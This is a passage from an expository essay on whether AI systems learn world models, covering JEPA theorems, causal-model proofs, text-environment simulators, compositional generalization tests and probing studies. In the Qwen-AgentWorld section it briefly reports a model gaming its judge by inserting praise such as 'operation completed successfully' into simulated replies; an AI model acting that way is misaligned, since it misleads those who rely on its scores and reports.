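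*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) considers a world whose hidden state is a list of *N* independent quantities. Each drifts randomly around its average and follows a bell curve, with correlation ρ between successive values. Suppose a representation of this state also follows the standard bell curve in all *N* dimensions. The paper proves that the representation's average squared change from one moment to the next is at least 2(1 − ρ)*N*, and that the change reaches this minimum only if the representation is the true state, possibly rotated or reflected. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument, apart from some standard background results.

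The rotation is harmless for some purposes and awkward for others. If the state of a greenhouse is its temperature *T* and its brightness *B*, on standard scales, the network may store 0.6*T* + 0.8*B* and 0.8*T* − 0.6*B*. These two numbers contain all the information, but neither is the temperature. *DSReg* (autumn 2026) aims to recover each quantity separately, up to sign and order, and *I Act Therefore I Am* (autumn 2026) aims to use the actions to recover the underlying causes.

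Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among the worlds they consider, this guarantee holds only for bell-curve worlds. Chess games and conversations are not bell-curve worlds, so the case for using JEPA on them has to rest on experiments.

*LeWAM*, published in October 2026, trains one network both to predict the next state and to choose actions, whereas earlier systems usually learned prediction first. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, but Tech Times reported in June that it had about a dozen staff and no product.

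Others share LeCun's interest in world models but want them to produce output people can look at. The Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI released PAN 2 in November. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that the model predicts changes in an internal state and then turns them into video, which people can compare with what really happens. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates images, video and 3D scenes directly. JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers, so it is reasonable to worry that nobody could see when one loses track of a cup.

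These results all concern video, robots and simulated worlds, and none shows that a JEPA would give better advice about tires. Their relevance to language models depends on the broader claim that no system can be reliable without a world model. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind bear on that claim.

### Why a good cue can stop working

A cook has to decide whether to put on gloves before picking up a plate that stands under a red lamp. In one kitchen the lamp is an indicator, which comes on when the plate is hot. In another it is a heat lamp, which warms the plate. Suppose the two kitchens have produced identical records of 100 plates:

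| | Plate hot | Plate cold |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 18 | 8 |
| Lamp off | 2 | 72 |

The cook earns a point for wearing gloves when the plate is hot or using bare hands when it is cold. In both kitchens the best rule is to wear gloves when the lamp is on, which earns 90 points out of 100. Then an electrical fault leaves the lamp on permanently.

In the first kitchen, the fault doesn't affect the plates, so 20 in 100 are still hot. Following the old rule now means wearing gloves every time, which earns 20 points, while bare hands would earn 80. In the second kitchen, the lamp heats the plates, so about 69 in 100 (18 out of 26) are hot, and gloves are still the better choice.

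More records of the same kind would not help the cook, because both kitchens produce the same ones. The fault is an intervention, a change made to one part of a system from outside it, and the right response depends on what causes what. A cook who hears about the fault and chooses well in either kitchen must have information that is not in the records.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, generalize from cases like this one. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision after observing part of its environment and receives a payoff *U*. It has these conditions:

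- A finite set of variables, each with finitely many values, describes the environment and includes every common cause.
- The decision does not change the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. Gloves don't cool the plate.
- The best way of deciding depends on how likely the different states of the environment are.
- The agent copes with every local intervention, and with random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for example by forcing the lamp on.
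- The agent learns which intervention has occurred but gets no chance to practise afterwards.

Coping means having bounded regret. For each intervention σ, the agent's expected payoff must come within δ of the best achievable:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

Here π<sub>σ</sub> is the agent's decision rule and π*<sub>σ</sub> is the best one. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such environments, someone who knows the payoff rule can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small and disappear when δ is zero. When δ is above zero, the model may miss weak causal links. The proof excludes finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable's effects on the average payoff cancel exactly.

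The proof looks for the point at which the decision flips. Suppose the lamp in the first kitchen is stuck on and somebody also heats each plate with probability *q*. Gloves become the better choice once more than half the plates are hot:

$$q + (1-q) \times 0.2 = 0.5, \quad \text{so } q = 0.375$$

An observer who sees the cook switch to gloves at *q* = 0.375 can work backwards to find that 20% of plates are hot on their own. In the second kitchen, with the same stuck lamp, the cook wears gloves even at *q* = 0. With enough such tests, the observer can work out both the probabilities and the direction of the causes.

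The converse also holds, since an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these interventions. But the robustness requirement is strict, because it covers interventions on every variable in the environment, including those the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned less.

### What an agent with long goals must have learned

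Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals and keep the environment fixed. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The chance of each outcome depends only on the current state and action, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must choose its actions without randomness and, for every such goal, succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's probability of success.

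If *n* is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate of *P*, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an agent can press a button that opens a door with some unknown probability. It must choose between two goals, at most 30 openings in 100 presses or more than 30, and its first move commits it to one. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. Repeating the choice with other thresholds shows where the agent switches goals, and if it switches at 30, the door opens about 30% of the time.

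For an outcome with a 50% chance and an agent that achieves 80% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.11 when *n* is 51 and 0.025 when *n* is 1,001. But if the chance is 1 in 1,000, the bound at *n* = 51 is 0.007, seven times the chance itself, so an agent can meet the standard without having learned that the event is possible. This matters for robustness because rare events are often the ones that make a system fail.

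The theorem does not apply to agents that only need to bring about an immediate result. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices carry no information about the probabilities. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they also tested agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The reconstruction still worked well on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

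### What the theorems leave open

Richens and colleagues point out that their proof shows that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof therefore doesn't establish a world model in the sense of internal states that a system tracks and uses. The theorem also doesn't recover every causal fact. If the lamp lights and the plate heats up within the same step, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next don't determine which caused the other.

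An agent with a good model of the world could still fail at a task because it plans badly. A language model that advises walking to the tire shop has failed one of the many tests it would have to pass to have bounded regret, but it may still have learned something about cars.

Both theorems also make no assumption about how an agent learned, so they would apply to a model trained only on text if it met their conditions. Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model if its training data are compatible with several, as the record of 100 plates is. But one sentence, "the lamp keeps the plates warm", would be enough to identify which kitchen the cook is in. People constantly intervene in the world and write down what happened, so text contains the results of many experiments that the model did not perform.

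Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, makes a related point about next-token prediction. Predicting the next word after "she pulled the plug, and the bath" teaches a model about the consequences of an action. Predicting it after "the bath was empty because she had" teaches the model which action explains a change, and predicting it after "she wanted to empty the bath, so she" teaches it what to do to reach a goal. The model learns all three from the same training objective, but only for things that people write about.

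### Worlds made of text

If models can learn the consequences of actions from text, developers can also train them to predict those consequences directly. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to simulate five text environments by predicting the environment's reply to each action. For four of the environments, they trained on recordings of GPT-4o doing household chores (ALFWorld), science tasks (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). For the fifth, StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing examples of calls to software tools.

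They measured fidelity in two ways. An exact match means that the predicted reply, including whether the task is complete, is identical to the real one. The consistency ratio tests whole episodes. An agent works inside the simulator, the researchers replay its actions in the real environment, and they divide the success rate of the replays by the agent's usual success rate there. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

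| Environment | Exact match, best large model with three examples | Exact match after training | Consistency ratio, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | n/a |

LeCun's complaint applies to exact match, which counts a correct state as a mistake if it is worded differently. Part of the gain from training therefore probably comes from learning the environment's phrasing. In TextWorld, for example, exact match was only 71%, but the consistency ratio was 0.92. However, ALFWorld's simulator also held up in room types absent from its training, which phrasing alone would not explain.

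WebShop was hard because the simulator had to make up search results. When the researchers started it from real results, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Simulators also did worse on unfamiliar behaviour. In SciWorld, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's episodes had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, while one trained on episodes from four agents had a ratio of 0.81. But training on four agents lowered the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.87 to 0.75.

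An agent can use such a simulator to rehearse a step it cannot undo. In WebShop, where checking out ends the task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9% when it could test a purchase up to 10 times first. GPT-5 gained about two points, and gained almost nothing when it could test 50 times. In the version published in July 2026, Li and colleagues also report a 15% gain on SciWorld for agents that learned to predict the environment before reinforcement learning.

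The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the idea to the environments where software agents work. Its seven domains are tool calls, web search, command-line terminals, software projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. Screens appear as text that lists the buttons and fields. Training draws on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The first stage ignores most replies that merely echo the agent's request, so the model learns less from predictable wording and more from what changed.

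GPT-5.2 scored 2,170 predictions against the real replies, from 0 to 100. It required correct file contents but accepted any plausible process number, so the score depends less on wording than exact match does. The larger simulator averaged 58.7, compared with 54.7 before this training and 58.3 for GPT-5.4, the best of the other models. Search was hardest, at 37.8, because a model cannot deduce a search engine's current results.

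In another experiment the team used reinforcement learning on terminals alone, and scores rose by 11.5 points on software projects, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on tool calls. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the gains to general knowledge of how environments respond. But they appeared within the first 10 training steps, and practice with terminals can hardly teach what a web page contains. The model may have learned mostly how to present answers so that the judge would score them well. The team caught a model doing something similar when it inserted praise such as "operation completed successfully" into its simulated replies.

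Results for agents avoid this problem because they come from real tasks. After training only to predict replies, without calling tools, a smaller model improved on all seven agent benchmarks. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 62.3 to 71.3 on a test of function calling. When it wrote down a prediction before acting, the prediction was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would choose a route before checking the recipient, and it changed the wrong settings until time ran out. After the training, it got the order right and fixed the fault.

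The team also used the simulator to train agents. Agents that practised searching in fictional worlds raised their score on a real search benchmark from 34.0 to 50.3, while practice with a live search engine raised it to 45.6. The fictional worlds probably worked better because they were less realistic. The simulator was instructed to leave the answer out of the search results, so the agents learned to open the full pages. Practice with simulated tool calls brought no clear gain without such instructions.

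These results show that language models can predict the consequences of their actions, though imperfectly, in worlds that consist of text, so LeCun's statement that they can't is too strong. The results also support his broader view, since practice at predicting states improved agents that had already learned from an enormous amount of prose.

### Whether pictures or a body are necessary

The simulator is strongest in the four text domains. On screens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.1 and the larger Qwen simulator scored 59.7. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the gap to training on images, which it says text-only world modelling cannot fully replace. This is plausible, because someone who has seen many web pages has a better idea of what a click will do. But the gap is only 1.4 points, the test presented every screen as text, and the models differ in many ways besides image training. Training on text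 descriptions of environments also raised the simulator's score on screens by 4.9 points.

Language tests also give mixed evidence. Images may have helped GPT-4 rate words, but they made no noticeable difference to guesses about missing Mandarin pronouns. A cleaner test would train the same network with and without images, then compare the two versions on text-only questions.

For physical skill, the case that models need more than text is much stronger. Eric Xing, who leads the university behind PAN 2, compares a language model to someone trying to learn to swim from theory. V-JEPA 2 supports his view, since it needed only 62 hours with robots after training on a great deal of video.

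Ma and Narayanan reply that grounding does not require a body, and this applies well to a terminal. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the next command fails regardless of what the agent predicted, and nobody has to interpret the failure. For someone who wants a program repaired, the terminal is the world that matters. A simulator's feedback is less reliable to learn from because it is itself a prediction, and the agent may learn the simulator's mistakes.

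Symbolic worlds also contain only what someone put into them. In a text game about errands, a player who walked to the tire shop could be told that there is no car to work on, and would learn that the car has to be there too. Advice about short distances does not teach this. The game can teach it without images, but only if it keeps track of where the car is.

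## The view that more data and better training are enough

A text game that keeps track of the car would be another source of training data, and using it wouldn't require any change to the model's design. People who think that more data and better training are enough expect most good ideas about language models to become training data in the same way, and they base this partly on history.

### The bitter lesson

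In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had repeatedly overtaken methods that build in human knowledge. Most computer-chess researchers wanted programs that used human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. The same happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition in the 1970s, methods that built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation.

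Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but it eventually stops producing gains and can even hold back further progress, whereas search and learning keep improving as more computation becomes available. He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for finding structure, not the structure itself.

This is a strong record, but it doesn't show that all built-in structure is a mistake. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image. People designed this structure into the network, and it lets what the network learns about a cat on the left also apply to a cat on the right. Convolution survived because it assumes very little about what is in the image.

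Chess and Go also have exact rules, so a program can play as many games as its computing budget allows and always determine who won. Nobody has a comparable way to generate and score ordinary conversations. Sutton ends by calling for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model that learns from its own attempts fits that description better than one that learns from what people have written.

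### What mathematical proofs show

Training on checked answers comes closer to what Sutton wanted, because the model tries things and a program checks whether they worked. This has worked best in mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a separate program to do the reasoning.

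A proof combines many known steps, and these problems were new to the models, so it is hard to maintain that networks only repeat combinations they have seen. The result is weaker evidence that models can reason about everyday errands, because a mathematical problem states its assumptions and a proof checker rejects wrong steps. Someone who asks about getting new tires doesn't mention that the car has to be at the shop, and no program checks whether the advice is good.

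In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, which have precise definitions and rules for combining them. "Only" seems too strong, but the difference they point to is real, because training that rewards correct answers needs a way to check which answers are correct. They propose writing down similar structures for other fields, such as networks of linked medical facts, and generating training problems from them.

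### A command to jump twice

Compositional generalization is a good test of the claim that training is enough, because no dataset contains every combination of familiar parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could not explain it. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the best-known test, SCAN, in which a network translates simple commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes `LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK`, because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. SCAN's thirteen words and small grammar produce 20,910 commands.

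They trained recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models, and held back different kinds of commands for testing. These were the best results:

| Commands held back from training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", which the network saw only alone | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", which the network saw only alone | 1.2% |

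In the random test, a network that had seen only about 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. But after seeing "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", the networks almost never handled "jump twice" correctly.

"Turn left" was easier because the action `LTURN` also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the network saw it in many surroundings, while `JUMP` occurred only on its own. When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 combinations it reached 88.4%. A person would probably need none, because people assume that jumping combines with other words the way walking does. These networks lacked that assumption, and seeing "jump" only by itself gave them little evidence for it.

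Even a network that handled "turn left" well correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed at "jump right and turn left". It had not learned the rule that a person would have used.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) brought the test closer to English. A network reads a sentence and writes a logical formula that says who did what. In training, the word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test includes sentences where it is the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test covers 21 kinds of difference like this between training and test sentences. The networks got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right but only 16–35% of those with such a difference. Two copies of a network that differed only in their random starting point could score very differently, so the training data had not determined what they learned. Kim and Linzen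 suggested that scoring higher would require a design with a stronger preference for structure.

Later work weakened that conclusion for some of the gaps. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of how the formulas are written strongly affected scores, so part of the difficulty was the notation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) pointed out that the tests with familiar words in new roles amount to filling fixed templates. The hedgehog sentence has the same shape as many training sentences. Tests with new sentence structures are harder. For example, a phrase like "the cake on the plate" only ever follows the verb in training, but the test puts one at the start, as in "The cake on the table burned".

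Making the networks larger didn't obviously help at that time. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and colleagues found in 2022 that performance on new combinations stayed flat or fell as they finetuned larger language models to turn sentences into formulas. When models learned from examples in the prompt instead, performance improved with size, but smaller finetuned models still did better than the larger ones.

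### Practice at composing

If networks lack the assumption that new words combine like old ones, training might supply it. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried this with a small transformer, the design behind current language models. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality. The training consists of episodes, and each episode is a tiny language with its own random rules. Some words stand for a coloured circle, and others are functions that act on the words around them. The language they used to test people works like this:

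- "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue.
- "fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "blicket" alternates its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

The network has to infer these rules from up to 14 examples of phrases with their circles, then interpret a new phrase such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug" (blue, green, red, green). The words mean something else in the next episode, so memorizing that "dax" is red doesn't help. Over 100,000 episodes, the network reduces its errors by getting better at inferring rules from a few examples and applying them to new combinations. Lake and Baroni then froze the network's parameters and tested it on a new language.

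The 25 people who took the same test gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. On outputs longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. In training, Lake and Baroni sometimes replaced the right answer with a typical human mistake, about as often as people had made one, so the network learned to be wrong at roughly the human rate. But when the network from the most systematic training run gave its most probable answer each time, it got every question right.

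The method also worked on some of the older tests. On combinations with "jump" in SCAN, an ordinary transformer was wrong 99.27% of the time and the one trained on episodes 0.22%. On the COGS tests with familiar words in new roles, the ordinary transformer was wrong only 6.08% of the time, which shows that those tests had already become much easier by 2023, and the one trained on episodes was wrong 0.87% of the time. But the transformer trained on episodes got everything wrong on SCAN commands that need longer sequences and on the three COGS tests with new sentence structures.

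Lake and Baroni explain that the method works if the new episode resembles the training episodes. They had created the episodes for SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words, which gives practice with new words but not with new structures. With meta-learning, the network therefore doesn't have to see "jump twice" in training, but its training still has to include the kind of generalization being tested.

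### When scale works

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* is the title and the main claim of a paper from 2025 that used no special training. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built families of artificial tasks out of modules, each of which is a table of numbers. With 16 modules and three in each task, there are 560 ways to choose the modules. A task works as follows:

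$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k} z_k \Theta_k x\Big)$$

Here *x* is a list of input numbers, Θ<sub>k</sub> is the table for module *k*, and *z<sub>k</sub>* is how strongly the task uses that module (zero if it doesn't). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final table that all tasks share. The network being trained receives *x* and a description of the task, such as "use module A and module B", but not the tables, and has to predict the output.

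Redhardt and colleagues found that an ordinary network's predictions on unseen tasks became nearly perfect as they increased its size and the number of training tasks. This held for six ways of describing the task, including showing only examples of it. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They also prove that a network can get arbitrarily close to the right answers on all the tasks using a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules the tasks are built from. Memorizing each task separately would take exponentially more neurons. The proof shows that such a network exists, but whether training always finds it remains open.

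The result comes with a condition on the training data. Every module has to appear, and no group of modules may appear only among themselves. A restaurant bill shows why. Suppose one menu offers soup or salad, followed by fish or pasta, and another offers bread or olives, followed by steak or rice. Someone sees only the totals:

| First menu | Total | Second menu | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and fish | 14 | Bread and steak | 17 |
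| Soup and pasta | 12 | Bread and rice | 9 |
| Salad and fish | 16 | Olives and steak | 18 |
| Salad and pasta | 14 | Olives and rice | 10 |

The bills do not determine what soup and steak would cost together. If the soup costs 4 and the steak 15, the total is 19. But the bills would be the same if the soup and the salad each cost 1 less and the fish and the pasta each cost 1 more, and then the total would be 18. A million more bills from the same two menus would leave both totals possible. With a single bill for soup and steak, we could also work out the price of the other combinations. For example, if soup and steak cost 19, then soup and rice cost 11, because rice is 8 cheaper than steak.

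Redhardt and colleagues prove that in their tasks, if the modules fall into groups that never mix, different rules produce identical training data, so no learner can be sure of picking the right one. In their experiments, a few very common modules did no harm, but modules that rarely appeared in training led to noticeably worse results.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found much the same for images. Networks handled new combinations better when they were trained on more varied ones, but not when they were only given more data. The paper also proves that a network can generalize perfectly from a few combinations if it represents concepts as parts that add up, as the prices on the bills do. *COGITAO* (2025) tested Redhardt and colleagues' idea on visual puzzles by enlarging networks from 1 million to 25 million parameters,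 and found no significant improvement on new combinations. But the number of training examples stayed at 100,000, and Redhardt and colleagues had claimed that size helps when there is enough data.

### Combinations that only look new

A test of new combinations can also be easier than it appears. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. One function keeps only the vowels and another returns the most frequent letter. Applied to "banana", the first gives "aaa" and the second then gives "a". The opposite order also gives "a", and the two orders give the same result for any string whose most frequent letter is a vowel. They call this composition equivalence. A network that practised one order can pass a test on the other without combining the functions,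 since it has already learned what the whole sequence does.

They then varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training data. Networks trained only on final answers were right 4% of the time when no test sequence had an equivalent and 70% of the time when all did. The first condition was very strict, because two sequences counted as equivalent if their outputs matched on as few as 1% of random strings. With a 95% threshold, accuracy in that condition rose to 84%, because many partly similar sequences counted as different and stayed in the training data.

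In another experiment, which doesn't depend on any cut-off, each function replaced every letter with another according to a random table, so no two sequences of functions did the same thing overall. Networks trained on final answers got none of the new sequences right, even those with only two functions. Networks trained to write out the result of each step were almost always right. Both kinds of network had the same design, so this supports the view that better training can be enough.

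Writing out steps did not remove the need for coverage. Pruthi and colleagues measured how much the use of functions differs between training and test, for each position in the sequence:

$$D = \sum_{f} P_{\text{test}}(f)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(f)}{P_{\text{train}}(f)}$$

*P*(*f*) is how often function *f* occurs in that position. Suppose that only sorting and shifting can come first, and that each does so half the time in the test. *D* is then zero if each also came first half the time in training, about 0.51 if sorting came first 90% of the time, and infinite if shifting never came first. As the average of *D* over positions rose, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of network.

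Pruthi and colleagues also finetuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict what short programs would output. Its accuracy on a program rose substantially when the training data included a different program that did the same job, even after they replaced the function names with random strings. It hardly improved on programs without such a counterpart. They don't claim that equivalence is the only reason for this difference, because they could not control how real programs differ. Recognizing a familiar job in unfamiliar code is still useful to someone who just wants the right output, but it doesn't help with a new job.

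It is difficult to know which tasks are new to a large language model, because, as Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) note in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, it may have met the test combinations somewhere in its enormous training text. They therefore show the model all the data and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. In their puzzle, a string of four letters determines a grid of 16 cells, and each letter controls four of the cells. A short program would treat each letter separately, and a poor one would list all 16 strings with their grids. They score programs from 0, for such a list, to 100, for full use of the structure.

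OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled one row, 57.1 when each controlled a square block, 27.3 when each controlled a column and 0.7 when each controlled four cells scattered at random. The rule is equally simple in all four versions, and only the layout changes. Rows are the easiest to see in text because their cells are next to each other. In the random version, o3-mini's programs were almost always correct, but they were little more than lists. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better. Still, the results show how a model can have all the data and get every answer right without finding the rule.

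### Better training signals

Usually a developer finetunes a model to copy the correct answer one token at a time. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, started with this and then rewarded only the final result. For each training question the model writes eight answers, and each gets 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The training makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the other seven:

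$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight answers are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 11.9% to 18.5% on SCAN commands that need longer sequences than any in training. A variant that also gave partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern reached 23.4%. On questions that the model had to turn into database queries, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.5%, or 83.4% with partial credit.

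These gains came mostly from choosing better among answers that the model could already produce. When Fu and Liu allowed ten attempts at each long SCAN command, the model got at least one right 23.8% of the time without reinforcement learning and 24.4% in the best version with it. This makes sense with an all-or-nothing reward, because if all eight answers to a question are wrong, they receive the same score and the model learns nothing from that question. So rewarding outcomes makes a model more reliable at what it can sometimes do, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to add new abilities. Partial credit made little difference. With it, the model got about 92% of the positions in the pattern right on average, but one wrong position makes a whole sequence wrong.

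An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, looked for a training signal inside the network. A homomorphism is a translation that preserves how things combine. Logarithms are an example, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If a network has learned that "twice" works the same way on any action, its internal state for "jump twice" should follow from its state for "jump" by the same operation that takes "walk" to "walk twice". An and Du measure how far this fails:

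$$HE = \mathbb{E}\big[\,d\big(\Phi(e_1 \circ e_2),\ \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2)\big)\big]$$

Φ gives the network's internal state for an expression, *e*<sub>1</sub> ∘ *e*<sub>2</sub> is the combined expression, ⋆ is an operation trained to predict the combined expression's state from the states of its parts, and *d* is the distance between the predicted and actual states.

They trained small transformers on commands like SCAN's and inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands. As they added more, this error rose and accuracy on longer commands fell. The error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy, but accuracy only fell from about 47% to about 42%, so the measure has predicted differences only within a narrow range. Increasing the networks' depth from one layer to ten changed almost nothing. Networks trained on commands with two actions, which contain connecting words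 such as "then", did better than those trained only on single-action commands. Training on commands with three or four actions brought little further improvement.

An and Du then added the error to the quantity that training minimizes, and accuracy on longer commands improved (*p* = 0.023). It isn't clear that the improvement came from better composition. They define the combined state for "jump twice" as the average of the states for "jump" and "twice", and the operation receives both of those states. It could therefore drive the error to zero by learning to average them, whether or not the network treats "twice" consistently. The extra term may have helped in another way, such as by making the internal states less sensitive to the meaningless words.

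### Whether training can cover ordinary language

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the rules, so they could list the parts and choose which combinations the network would see. Redhardt and colleagues point out that the process underlying real data is mostly unknown, and that it is an open question which training data would support composition there. Supporters of more data can reply that adequate coverage may take less data than it seems. One bill linked the two menus, and ordinary text links almost every subject to every other. A model doesn't need to have read about every errand if it has learned what errands have in common.

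Rare parts are the difficulty. Redhardt and colleagues' networks did worse on them, and people seldom write down everyday facts that every reader already knows. Mathematics is different because a system can generate new problems and check its attempts without needing people to write about them. Long inputs are easier to handle. Recursive Language Models, for example, cut them into pieces of familiar length.

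Developers can also fill gaps in the training data themselves. With Belova and colleagues' networks of linked facts, they could count the parts and generate the missing combinations. The model trained on these problems could be ordinary, but people would have done much of the work that advocates of built-in structure ask for, in the training data instead of the network. Lake and Baroni's episodes are similar, because the researchers wrote the procedure that generates the languages. Sutton would presumably expect a method that needs less of this work to eventually do better.

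A method that depends on coverage can be robust by design for some kinds of input and not for others. Meta-learning for compositionality qualifies for new words, because someone can state the class of cases in advance and the network handles words whose combinations it never practised. The same network failed completely on longer sequences, so the method doesn't qualify there. For a chatbot that gives everyday advice, nobody has yet stated the class of cases it should handle or listed the parts of that class. Until someone does, a developer who adds examples of tire shops and car washes to the training data can't tell whether the model has learned something about errands or only about cars.

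## Does accurate prediction require a coherent model of the world?

Someone who can't tell from a model's answers whether it has learned about errands or only about cars could examine its internal states instead. Every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for each token. The usual tool for examining these lists is a probe, a small program that learns to estimate some fact about the input from the numbers while the model itself stays fixed. The simplest probes use a weighted sum:

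$$\hat{s} = Wh + b$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *ŝ* is the estimate, and training finds the weights *W* and the constant *b*. If a model has read "Put the watch into Box 1" and a probe can predict from *h* that the watch is in Box 1, the model's states contain that information.

### Whether a model uses what a probe finds

Even if a probe can recover information from a model's states, the model may not use that information in its answer. A large probe can also learn to solve the problem itself, and a probe that always returns "no" scores well if a fact is nearly always false. The linguists Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster found in 2023 that most of the accuracy in an influential earlier study came from easy cases of this kind. To test whether a model uses some information, an experimenter has to intervene on the model's states.

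In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B, an open model trained on code, a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" and an unfinished sentence, "Box 2 contains the". Their probes of the model's internal states could distinguish objects that were in a box, objects that had been removed from it and objects that had never been there. The probes worked at the word "jar", and even better at the number "2".

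They then erased the information that the probes relied on, one layer at a time. When they erased it at "jar" in the early layers, the model listed the jar again. When they erased it at "2", the model still left the jar out. So the model's states contained good information about which box had lost the jar, but its answer depended on a mark attached to the jar, which applies to every box.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may survive in a form that the erasure misses. Tang and colleagues also changed the states at the box number in two other ways, again with no effect.

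### Early evidence from games, places and programs

The best-known positive result concerns Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, now called Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Their probes could recover the contents of each square from the model's internal states. When they changed those states to match a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even if no real game could have produced it. This intervention is much stronger evidence of a world model than a probe alone.

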